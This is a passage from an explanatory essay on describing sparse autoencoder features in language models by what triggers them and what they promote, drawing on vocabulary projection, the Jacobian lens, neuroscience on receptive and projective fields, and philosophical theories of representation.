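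Some of the features may also have looked dead only because the corpus lacked inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never activated on 10 million tokens of one web corpus. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. The revival experiment shows that output-side descriptions can help find an input that activates a feature when a corpus scan missed it, but the experiment had no control, so we can't tell how often these descriptions do better than trying tokens at random.

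### What a list of tokens leaves out

Both methods describe effects by listing vocabulary tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this suits features whose effects are easy to name but may fail for others, such as features that track position. A feature that makes sentences longer or a tone more formal might raise hundreds of tokens slightly, and the top 20 or 50 tokens could look unrelated. The list also depends on how the model divides words, and a fragment such as "pre" could begin many different words.

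Vocabulary projection also leaves out the later layers. Geva and colleagues recognised this in 2020, when they called it naïve to assume that every layer uses the same coordinates as the output. A feature in an early layer may act mainly by activating other features, and its direct effect on the logits could be accidental. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection-based labels predicted effects less accurately in early layers than in later ones.

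Labels from either method can also fail to distinguish promotion from suppression. The explainer model receives tokens from both ends of the list, and for vocabulary projection the instructions describe them only as "a list of tokens related to a specific vector". If the invented neuron had the write vector (0, −3, 0), it would lower the logit of "France", but its label could still be "France". Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they ignored the distinction for simplicity. Their test of effects would not expose the error because it uses both positive and negative clamps, so the judge could find text about France whether the neuron raised or lowered that logit.

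In 2022, Geva and colleagues found that tokens usually reach the top of the ranking because a few strong values push them up, while tokens that lose the top place receive little direct push down. This might suggest that promotion is the safer guess, but in the last few layers some values did push the leading token down strongly. Anyone choosing a feature for steering would still want to know whether it promotes or suppresses a token, and listing promoted and suppressed tokens separately seems an easy improvement.

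### Following an effect through later layers

The newer Jacobian lens is a way to include the later layers without clamping each feature in turn. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it to find the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change after a tiny change to each number in the stream at layer ℓ. They average it over 1,000 prompts:

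J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers each position t and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Multiplying a feature's direction d by J_ℓ and then by the output matrix gives a score for each vocabulary token. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be ordinary vocabulary projection. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two methods nearly agree in the last several layers, and in earlier layers the Jacobian lens gives readable results where projection does not.

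To test whether the lens finds directions that affect the model's output, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

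Another experiment shows why effects on later tokens matter. The team added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading a user's message. The model did not start writing about lightning, but it named lightning when it later said what thought it had detected. A method that looks only at the next token would have missed this effect.

The lens still describes effects one token at a time. Barez and colleagues add that it works best in the middle of the network, between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Before that range its lists are noisy, and after it they show only the output the model is about to give. The lens also records the average effect of a very small change. In the invented example, the second neuron is already active on the token "Paris", so a small increase in the first neuron raises only "the" there. On other tokens the second neuron is inactive, so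 the same increase raises only "France". Because "Paris" is rare, the average would mostly show "France". It would also miss that a large increase on those other tokens activates the second neuron.

Several groups have since examined what this averaging preserves. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the lens as a local linear approximation of the later layers and analyse its bias. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) breaks the averaged Jacobian into separate channels, each leading from an input direction v_i to an output direction u_i with strength σ_i. The lens direction for token q is then

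j_q = Σᵢ σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, w_q⟩ vᵢ

where w_q is the token's row in the output matrix. A channel contributes a lot to a token's direction if it carries a strong average effect and its output lines up with that token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a successor by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that keeps one matrix for each layer but estimates it differently. The confusion between promotion and suppression is also avoidable here: *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens for each direction.

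Some features will have little effect for the lens to describe. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) examined the averaged Jacobian for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and found that a small number of directions account for most of the average effect on the output. It warns that directions with little effect may still carry meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they split the model's vectors for whole concepts into two parts. The part they could build from 16 lens directions held only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance, yet swapping it moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An output-side label for such a vector would account for most of its effect on the model's reports but leave more than 90% of its variance undescribed.

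## Receptive fields, projective fields and the view that users of a signal fix its meaning

Decades before anyone labelled the features of a language model, neuroscientists had to choose whether to explain a neuron by what triggers it or by what it affects. They usually describe a sensory neuron by its receptive field, the stimuli that drive it. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel reported that neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, recall that researchers generally thought these neurons detected the boundaries of objects. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network whose units had similar receptive fields but a different function. A neuron's receptive field leaves out its connections to neurons at later stages of processing,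 which Lehky and Sejnowski call its projective field.

### Curvature from shading

The network's task was to work out how a surface curves from gradual changes of light and dark in its image. Through any point, a surface bends most sharply along one line and least sharply along another at right angles to it. Geometers call these two values the principal curvatures. On a tin can, one runs around the can and the other, which is zero, runs from top to bottom. The network had to give both curvatures and their orientation, although the direction of the light varied from image to image. (The light always came from somewhere above, since a hollow lit from below can look like a bump lit from above.)

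As Sejnowski and Lehky describe it, the network has 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. The inputs form two overlaid grids of 61 units each. Units in one grid respond to a bright spot with a darker surround and units in the other to the reverse, much like cells in the retina. The outputs form a grid of four rows and six columns, and each column is tuned to a different orientation. Two rows cover the smaller curvature, one for convex surfaces and one for concave, and the other two do the same for the larger curvature. The designers chose the properties of the input and output layers but left the hidden layer to training. They showed the network 2,000 images, one at a time, over about 40,000 trials. After each trial they adjusted the connections slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. By the end, the outputs correlated with those values at 0.9 on average.

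Most hidden units ended up with oriented receptive fields like those of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Anyone who tested them only with bars of light would probably have called them bar or edge detectors. But the training images contained no sharp boundaries, so the units can't have been learning to find edges.

Their outgoing connections suggested what they did instead. One unit's connections varied strongly from column to column of the output grid and little from row to row, so it mainly supplied information about the direction of greatest curvature. Another strongly inhibited the rows for convex surfaces, whatever the orientation, so it helped tell bumps from hollows. A few units with circular receptive fields distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared each time Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network from new random connections.

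This shows that one kind of receptive field is compatible with two quite different functions, but not that neurons in a cat's cortex estimate curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing those neurons with curved surfaces. They also warned that some hidden units might work together in ways that looking at single units could not reveal.

The projective fields in this network were unusually easy to interpret because the designers had decided in advance what each output unit stood for. A cortical neuron mostly connects to other neurons, and those connections don't explain much until someone establishes what the other neurons are for. Receptive fields would not have shown what the output units stood for. The units were designed to stand for curvature, but when Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars of light, they found that the units were tuned to a bar's orientation and sensitive to its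 length, as some cells in the visual cortex are.

### The projective field of a real cell

Measuring a projective field in living tissue means controlling one cell and recording from many others at once. Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells and Its Modulation*, did this in the salamander's retina. A bipolar cell receives signals from the light receptors and passes them on to ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Asari and Meister injected current into single bipolar cells to raise or lower their voltage, and compared the firing rates of nearby ganglion cells in the two conditions. They counted indirect effects through intermediate cells as well as direct connections, so their projective field is broader than Lehky and Sejnowski's. (Vocabulary projection and token change differ in the same way.)

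The bipolar cells' projective fields averaged 0.42 mm across, while their receptive fields averaged only 0.16 mm. A bipolar cell could excite one ganglion cell and inhibit another at the same distance. Even a ganglion cell right next to the bipolar cell had only about a 50% chance of receiving a detectable excitatory effect. Ganglion cells' responses took from about 10 milliseconds to about a second to peak. No one could have predicted most of this from the bipolar cells' receptive fields.

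The projective field also depended on what else was shown to the retina. When Asari and Meister lit the whole retina with a flickering light, the influence of single bipolar cells fell sharply and their most distant effects disappeared. A moving pattern far from the recorded cells had a more selective effect, weakening about a quarter of the connections and strengthening about a tenth. It in effect rerouted the signal from one type of bipolar cell, increasing that type's influence on one type of ganglion cell and reducing its influence on the others.

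Asari and Meister then asked whether one could combine the two descriptions to predict the behaviour of the whole circuit. If the retina were linear, the receptive field of a ganglion cell would be

R_G(x) = Σ_y R_B(x − y) · P_B(−y)

where R_B is the receptive field of a bipolar cell, P_B is its projective field, and the sum runs over the positions y of all the bipolar cells in between. In words, light at x affects the ganglion cell through every bipolar cell it reaches, in proportion to that bipolar cell's influence. The predicted receptive field was much too large. Asari and Meister think this is partly because they had measured projective fields mostly in the dark, when the retina is quiet and the influence of one cell travels far, and receptive fields under a flickering stimulus. They probably also missed many weak inhibitory effects. So even two accurate descriptions, one of each end,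 may not add up if the measurements come from different conditions.

### Cells that track a decision without driving it

A neuron's activity can correlate closely with an animal's behavior and still contribute little to it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this in two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, judged its overall direction, and reported their judgment by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion in particular directions. The firing rates of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) rise or fall gradually during the trial, and do so faster when the motion is stronger, as though the neurons were adding up evidence.

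The team first measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 means no relation. Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. On these recordings alone, LIP seems a more likely site for the decision than MT.

They then silenced each area in turn with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, and performance recovered when the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug did not affect. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The drug had clearly worked, because the recordings showed silent neurons and, in another task where the monkeys could choose freely between two targets, they picked the one on the affected side about 9 percentage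 points less often.

One possible explanation for this null result is that other areas carry the same signal and take over when LIP is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the affected side, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and still found no clear effect. But they acknowledged that LIP might work in parallel with other regions that make it unnecessary for this task. They also noted that they had placed a choice target, but never the moving pattern itself, in the affected part of the visual field.

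Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, replied that the earlier experiment concerned the motor side of a decision, where to move, and had neglected how the animal evaluates what it sees. According to UChicago News, monkeys in their task looked towards a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, and towards a red one if they moved the opposite way. The monkeys' decisions got worse while the drug was active in LIP and recovered when it wore off, according to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*. When the same pool of neurons was recorded after the drug had worn off, its activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' decisions.

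*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022) reports this result in four monkeys trained on two tasks. It makes compensation a more serious explanation of the 2016 null result than Katz and colleagues' own checks had suggested. The paper also describes Zhou and Freedman's biases as small, and contrasts them with the striking ones that Chen and colleagues found in 2020 when they cooled a larger region that includes LIP. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) aimed to separate causal from noncausal signals in MT and another visual area, V4, by measuring choice probability before and after silencing local neurons.

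On balance, this evidence suggests that LIP contributes to some visual decisions, though its contribution is probably smaller or more replaceable than its activity would indicate. Katz and colleagues' main point holds either way, because the area with the stronger correlation had a much weaker effect than the other in their task. Whether LIP activity represents the decision depends on what representation requires.

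### Indicators and consumers

Philosophers who work on this question start from the fact that a representation can be false, which correlation alone cannot explain. Suppose a frog's neuron fires at both flies and lead pellets. Its firing correlates with flies-or-pellets, so if that were what it represented, it would never be wrong. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes the main positions, explains error by appealing to function. A state can have a function that it fails to perform, just as a heart that stops pumping blood still has the function of pumping it.

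Fred Dretske held that a state means what it has the function of indicating. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he describes how a state can acquire that function through learning. At first the state indicates some condition, meaning that it normally occurs only when the condition holds. Learning then connects the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition, and from then on the state has the function of indicating it. For example, a jay that gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly learns to avoid whatever looks like one. When it later avoids a harmless viceroy, which has similar wings, its internal state misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch.

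Effects also matter in Dretske's theory, although he is often classed with those who look at the input. If the jay's internal state had no control over behaviour, it would have no content of this kind. The state has a function because of its effects, and what it indicated explains which function that is.

Ruth Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) gives a larger role to a signal's consumers, the systems that respond to it. On her account, a signal means whatever condition must hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that historically made them useful. Beavers slap the water with their tails as an alarm, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the slap means danger. It would still mean danger if most alarms were false, as long as diving helped often enough when danger was real. Theories based on indication have trouble with such a signal, because a slap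 that is usually a false alarm hardly indicates danger.

Karen Neander accepted that content depends on function but located that function on the input side. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she argues that a sensory state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. Consumers may explain why evolution kept the system, but they don't determine what its states are about.

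### The frog's fly

The standard test case comes from "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), in which Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond best to small, dark, moving objects. A frog snaps at such objects, and in the wild this usually gets it an insect. It will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. Suppose for simplicity that one kind of neuron fires at such an object and triggers the snap. Whether the firing is correct depends on the content one assigns to it:

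| Content of the firing | Edible fly | Edible beetle | Poisonous fly | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Fly | Correct | Error | Correct | Error |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Error | Error |

The neuron's firing and the frog's snap are the same in all four cases, so recording the neuron's response to these objects can't show which row is correct. Neander's theory supports "small dark moving thing", and Millikan's supports "food", because the snap helps the frog only when what it swallows is nourishing.

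The main objection to Dretske's theory is that it doesn't clearly favour any row. In the frogs' past, the neuron indicated food by indicating small dark moving things, most of which were flies. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish between descriptions that pick out the same objects. A frog that caught the flies also caught the food and the small dark things. Dretske partly conceded this for simple inborn mechanisms, but he thought learning could do better, because an animal that learns to recognise the same thing by several cues has a state that no single cue explains. This answer is plausible for the jay if it learns to know monarchs by more than their wings, but it leaves the frog's neuron without a definite content.

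Millikan's theory gives a definite answer, but critics think it can credit an animal with contents far beyond anything the animal can detect. Paul Pietroski (1992) invented creatures called kimus to make this objection. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that responds to red, and the kimu likes the experience so much that it climbs a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at that hour, so the kimu survives, as do its descendants, which inherit the taste for red. On a consumer theory, the state that sends them uphill seems to mean something like "no snorfs this way", although no kimu could recognise a snorf. It seems more natural to say that the kimus see red and happen to avoid snorfs as a result.

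A defender of Millikan can accept the conclusion, because the theory never required an animal to be able to tell its food from a good imitation. But the objection does show that, although consumer-based content explains why a behaviour was worth having, it can be a poor guide to what will trigger the behaviour.

Neander used research on toads to argue for the input-side view. Jörg-Peter Ewert had moved strips of card past toads and found that they hunt a strip that moves lengthwise, like a worm, and mostly ignore the same strip when it moves upright. He traced the difference to particular cells in the brain. Nutritional value plays no part in that explanation, since the strips had none. Toads with damage to an area that normally inhibits those cells also snap at large objects. Neander can describe this as misrepresentation, because the cells fire as if an object had the right shape when it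 does not. A theory on which the cells represent food would count a healthy toad that snaps at card as making the same kind of error as the damaged toad, though only the damaged toad has anything wrong with its vision.

The usual objection is that Neander's content explains too little of the animal's success and failure. On her view, a healthy toad that snaps at a card represents it correctly but gets no food. To explain why snapping is ever worthwhile, one has to add that things of this shape are usually food, which is the fact consumer theorists used to determine the content. Another objection is that the toad's visual system responds to a pattern of light on the retina as well as to the object, so it is unclear why the cells don't represent the pattern. Neander answered that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and that this order fixes the content.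 The answer is reasonable, but by the same reasoning one could say that the system responds to the object as a means of responding to food.

Neander and Millikan seem to be explaining different things. Neander's description is better for predicting when a toad will snap, and Millikan's is better for explaining what the snap is good for. It is harder to settle whether only one of the things they describe should be called "content".

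Neither theory equates a signal's meaning with its effect. The frog's neuron causes a snap, but for Millikan its content is the condition that makes snapping useful. In "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), she adds that simple signals like this one have two contents, a description of how things are and a directive about what to do. An output-side explanation of a feature is closest to the directive. For the invented neuron that fires on "Paris" and promotes "France", the directive would be "raise France", and the description would be something like "France is likely to come next", since that is when promoting it improves the model's prediction. Paulo and colleagues' loose description of their reputation feature's trigger has the same form: contexts where the next words are likely to concern reputation. On a consumer theory this would be the right description, although it looks like a second-best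 description of the input.

### Requiring information and use

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) draws on both traditions. Shea begins with a system that reliably produces some outcome, and does so because producing it helped in the past, through evolution, learning or the system's own survival. In his account, an internal state gets its content from a relation between the state and the world, which the system exploits to produce the outcome. The relation may be a correlation or a match of structure, as when connections among cells in a rat's hippocampus correspond to distances between places and the rat uses them to plan a route. If a state correlates with many conditions, its content is determined by the ones that directly explain how the system succeeds at its task.

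For the frog's signal, Shea's theory seems to favour the content "food", or something close to it, because the signal's correlation with small dark things explains the frog's success only through its correlation with food. The theory doesn't require a separate consumer for every signal, so it is easier to apply to a brain, or an artificial network, in which many parts use a signal at once. But applying it requires knowing a good deal about how the system works before assigning a content.

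Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned ideas of this kind into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She proposes three conditions for saying that part of a model represents a property of its input:

- **Information:** the part's activations carry information about the property, which researchers can check by training a simple classifier to predict the property from them.
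- **Use:** the model uses that information for its task, so removing it should make the model do worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the part can get the property wrong, so changing its activations to indicate a different value should make the model behave as though the input had that value.

An input-side label, even a well-tested one, addresses only the information condition. Steering and ablation bear on the other two conditions, but only if the researcher has also established what information the part carries. By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has good input-side evidence and some output-side evidence. A feature known only from the tokens it promotes has not yet been shown to meet the information condition.

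The monkey experiments show that a brain area can meet the information condition without clearly meeting the use condition. LIP activity carries ample information about the monkey's choice, but Katz and colleagues found no evidence of use in their task, while Zhou and Freedman found some in theirs, so a claim about use has to name the task. There is good evidence that MT meets both conditions for the direction of motion, and there is also evidence of misrepresentation. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated small groups of MT neurons that preferred the same direction, and the monkeys' judgments shifted towards that direction. According to *Deficits in decision making*, Hanks and colleagues found a comparable but small effect in LIP in 2006, where stimulation biased choices towards the target those neurons represented. Katz and colleagues replied that such stimulation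 can also activate connected areas.

The use condition is the hardest of the three to rule out by experiment. If two parts of a system carry the same information and either is enough to produce the system's behavior, silencing one doesn't change that behavior, even though the system normally relies on both. A researcher who silenced them one at a time would conclude that neither represents the property, and would have to silence both together to discover the mistake.

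## The case for describing both ends and the link between them

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' trade-war feature fires on business competition and promotes the concept of war, so it is easy to misjudge from one label. A reader given only the label "business competition" wouldn't expect it to promote military vocabulary, and one given only "war" might look for it in texts about armies.

The example supports a third view, that a feature is a mapping from a trigger to an effect, so describing either end alone gives only half of it. Harding's conditions for representation also support this view, since they cover both what information a state carries and whether the model uses it. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, labels that combined input and output evidence generally did best. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) likewise defines an SAE feature as the pair of encoder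 and decoder directions, because either one may be interpretable when the other isn't. Earlier work usually defined it as the decoder direction alone.

### How often the two labels agree

Describing both ends would be wasted effort if their labels nearly always matched. To see how often they match, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 random features from SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. For each feature, they manually compared a label written from activating text with one written from vocabulary projection.

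The labels were similar for 41% of the features. One of these, in layer 3, relates to genres of storytelling at both ends. For another 23%, which the team called "composition", the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. A feature in layer 19 fires on references to political events and milestones and promotes units of time such as days, weeks and months, so it presumably helps the model predict words for when the events happened. For a further 23%, called "abstraction", the projected tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating text did. The team's example is a feature whose projected tokens suggest birdwatching and ornithology in general. The team saw no clear relation between the labels for the remaining 13%. One of these features fires on notable places, organisations and events, while its projected tokens suggest self-reflection and purpose.

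These shares cover only labels that passed both of the team's tests. In the first, sentences written to fit the label had to activate the feature more strongly than unrelated sentences did. In the second, a language-model judge had to use the label to pick out, from three sets of text, the set that the model wrote with the feature amplified. A label written from activating text passes the second test only if it also fits the feature's effect or the judge guesses correctly. The tests therefore tend to exclude features that activate on one thing and promote something quite different, so 41% is probably too high for features in general.

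### Three hypotheses and three scores

Liu and colleagues turned the third view into an automatic procedure. Their agent, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), is a language model that writes labels, tests them with experiments and decides what to revise. It keeps three hypotheses about each feature. The input hypothesis describes what activates the feature, the output hypothesis describes what the feature promotes when amplified, and the functional hypothesis explains how the two connect. For the feature that activates on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the functional hypothesis is that mentions of cats bias the model towards affectionate language.

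For the input hypothesis, let C be the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and R the share of near misses that leave it inactive. The score is their harmonic mean:

S_in = 2CR / (C + R)

This stays low when either number is low, so a label that is far too broad or far too narrow can't score well. A hypothesis needs at least 0.8 on both C and R to pass.

To score the output hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in text that already activates it, usually at the token where it fires most strongly. It keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most, and a judge marks the ones that fit the hypothesis. The score is

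S_out = (Σ⁺ a_v Δ_v − Σ⁻ a_v |Δ_v|) / Σ⁺ Δ_v

where Δ_v is the change in the logit of token v, and a_v is 1 if the token fits the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Σ⁺ adds up the tokens that rose and Σ⁻ the tokens that fell. The pass mark is 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The hypothesis "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The vaguer hypothesis "adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33, and fails. Liu and colleagues added this penalty for suppressed tokens because an earlier version of the score, based only on promoted tokens, favored very broad labels. The penalty also exposes labels that describe suppressed tokens as promoted, an error that the token lists of earlier output-side methods could not reveal.

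A judge assigns the functional score without a formula, giving a mark from 1 to 5 after reading the three hypotheses, the activating contexts and the logit changes. A 1 means that nothing supports a relation between the two ends, and a 3 means that the relation is plausible but weakly grounded. The pass mark is 4, which requires a clear relation with representative evidence from both ends. A 5 requires the relation to be specific and strongly supported.

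When a score is too low, DAFI diagnoses the cause and reruns only the affected steps. If near misses activate the feature, it adds exclusions to the input hypothesis. If the output hypothesis misses promoted tokens, it can gather more of them or try other prompts. If the link is weak, it can rewrite the functional hypothesis, or change the context, position or strength of the amplification and observe the effect again. It stops when all three hypotheses pass, when it makes no more progress or after ten rounds, and returns the best complete set. It also saves successful repairs for use on later features. For one feature in layer 18, none of the hypotheses passed at first, because the input hypothesis mixed words for adding with words such as "supplementary". After five rounds, the input hypothesis covered only words for adding, in several languages, and all three hypotheses passed, with a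 functional score of 5.

Across 250 features in Gemma-2 2B, the number that passed all three tests rose from 20 to 200. On 100 of these features, Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with one existing method on the input side and one on the output side. DAFI described triggers better than SAGE, mostly because it rejected more near misses (91.2% against 72.8%). The two were closer on prompts that should activate the feature (91.6% against 84.6%). On the output side, DAFI averaged 66.7% and the token-change method averaged 27.8%.

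The output comparison is weak evidence for the third view. DAFI revises its hypotheses until they do well on this score, while token change makes only one attempt. Token change also measures effects on random passages, whereas the score uses passages that activate the feature. DAFI's first drafts averaged only 32.5% across the 250 features, not much better than token change. The gain seems to come from repeated revision, which one could also apply to a label that describes only the output side.

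### Equivalent, Shift and Break

The better evidence for the third view comes from DAFI's comparison of the two ends. For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and the output hypotheses passed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort these features into three classes, then reviewed its choices. "Equivalent" means both ends express the same core concept. "Shift" means the concepts differ but the evidence supports a link between them. "Break" means each end has a well-supported description but no established link to the other.

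Shift was the largest class, with 63.7% of the features, followed by Equivalent with 29.3% and Break with 7.0%. On these figures, someone who knew only what triggers a well-described feature would have the wrong concept for its effect 70.7% of the time, the combined share of Shift and Break.

A feature in layer 12 is a typical Shift. It responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", so the functional hypothesis connects tourism with particular destinations. A feature in layer 24 responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks", and Liu and colleagues call it Equivalent because both ends concern masonry. Their example of a Break is a feature in layer 0 that responds to "progress" and related forms but promotes British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

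The first two examples are more alike than their separate classes suggest. Malibu is an instance of the topic of tourism, much as mortar is an instance of construction materials. Liu and colleagues also classify as a Shift a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes", though its input and output could easily be considered one concept. The boundary between Equivalent and Shift depends on how broadly one defines a concept, and a reader who used a broader definition could reclassify many Shift features as Equivalent.

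It is tempting to set the 29.3% beside Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 41% and conclude that the two ends agree less often than people first thought. The figures don't support that comparison, even though both come from Gemma-2 2B:

- **Samples:** half of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' features came from MLP layers, while all of Liu and colleagues' came from the residual stream, in five chosen layers. With only 100 features, the 41% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.
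- **Measured effect:** Gur-Arieh and colleagues used vocabulary projection for the output end, and Liu and colleagues used the results of amplification. In shallow layers, the latter note, projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, which would make the two labels look similar whatever the feature did.
- **Definitions:** "abstraction" has no counterpart among the three classes. Liu and colleagues count as a Shift a feature that responds to King Mswati III of Swaziland and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Under the older scheme this would probably be an abstraction.

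The two figures may not carry over to other models. Gemma 2 uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, and Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder directions of its SAEs are closely aligned. Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables, and the two ends of its features match tokens in quite different ways.

### Whether the links are real

A language model asked to connect two lists of words will usually find a connection. If the effects of the tourism and masonry features were swapped, for instance, the tourism feature would promote "mortar" and "limestone", and one could explain that tourists visit old stone buildings. With a little effort, one could even explain the "progress" feature, since British officials write letters about the progress of an enquiry.

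A control would show how serious this is. One could randomly pair the 215 effects with the 215 triggers, have DAFI write a functional hypothesis for each mismatched pair, and count how many pass. If few did, the 63.7% would be quite informative. Liu and colleagues report no such control, so the best available evidence is whether other judges agree.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the hypotheses. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged them again from the same evidence, without seeing the first marks. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 features without seeing the system's marks. Their pass decisions on the link matched the system's for 38 features in one case and 37 in the other. This agreement makes it unlikely that the judge was accepting links that informed people would find absurd. But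 people are also good at finding connections between lists of words, so their agreement doesn't replace the control.

The raters agreed less about the classes, on which the 63.7% and 70.7% figures depend. They chose the same class for only 70% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues don't report how often either rater agreed with the system's class.

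The procedure also favours finding links. When the functional score is low, DAFI gets more rounds to rewrite the link or find conditions that support one, and nothing comparable favours finding no link. The model that assigns the classes reads the finished functional hypothesis, its score and the judge's reasons before it decides whether a link exists, so its classification is hardly independent. Of the 215 features, 200 also passed the functional test and 15 failed. The 7.0% classed as Breaks is also 15 features, which suggests that the Breaks may simply be the features the earlier judge had already failed. Only 41 of the 200 features that passed got the top score of 5.

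A more basic worry is that a functional hypothesis may add no new prediction to the input and output descriptions. The input and output scores test predictions about when the feature fires and which tokens it raises. The functional score tests only whether an explanation connecting them is coherent and supported. The explanation can also mislead. DAFI's functional hypothesis for one feature is that currency terms evoke related countries, and the feature promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". An SAE feature adds the same decoder direction whatever triggered it, so this feature can't by itself make "dinar" bring up Iraq and "peso" bring up Mexico, as a reader might expect. Any such difference would have to come from other features or later layers. A feature is a mapping only in the limited sense that all its triggers have the same direct effect.

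One can study part of the link without a judge. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compute the cosine similarity between neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. A neuron with a high similarity adds more of the direction it detects, which they call enrichment. One with a strongly negative similarity reduces that direction, which they call depletion. For the invented neuron that fires on "Paris" and promotes "France", the similarity is 0. This method avoids the risk that a judge will find a connection that isn't there, but it doesn't give the meaning of either direction, so a Shift and a Break could have the same cosine.

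### When no link appears

A Break can result from an inadequate description of the feature. It means that the evidence has not established a link, and the evidence may be incomplete. For example, the "progress" feature may fire on that word mainly in British texts, a detail the input hypothesis leaves out. Comparing its activation in British and American passages would be a simple check.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example of unrelated labels may have a similar explanation. Its projection label includes self-reflection, purpose and generalisation, while its token-change label includes the word "general". The model that wrote the projection label may have read a philosophical theme into the plain word "general". A feature that promotes this word might well fire on the names of organisations, such as General Motors. This is a guess, but it shows how labelling could create an apparent mismatch.

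Other features may mainly affect things a list of tokens can't show, such as which positions the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect the next layer's attention. They then ablated these features and compared the effect of each with that of another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In every set of tests, the chosen features had a median effect on attention at least nine times as large. A token list for such a feature might describe only a side effect.

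Some Breaks may still be real, since SAE training does not require a feature's trigger and effect to make sense together. There is currently no good way to tell how many of the 15 are real.

### What a longer label costs

A label that describes both ends of a feature and the link between them takes much more computation to produce than a label for one end. DAFI used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, while token change used 4,840. At DAFI's rate, labelling one SAE with some 16,000 features would take about 12 billion tokens. This may be reasonable for a few features that someone plans to rely on, but it is far more expensive per feature than Paulo and colleagues' $200 for labelling a million.

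Longer labels are also harder to use, because people scanning hundreds of features want a few words for each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried having a language model condense the two descriptions, but the condensed labels did worse in their tests than labels that either joined the separate descriptions or came directly from the combined evidence.

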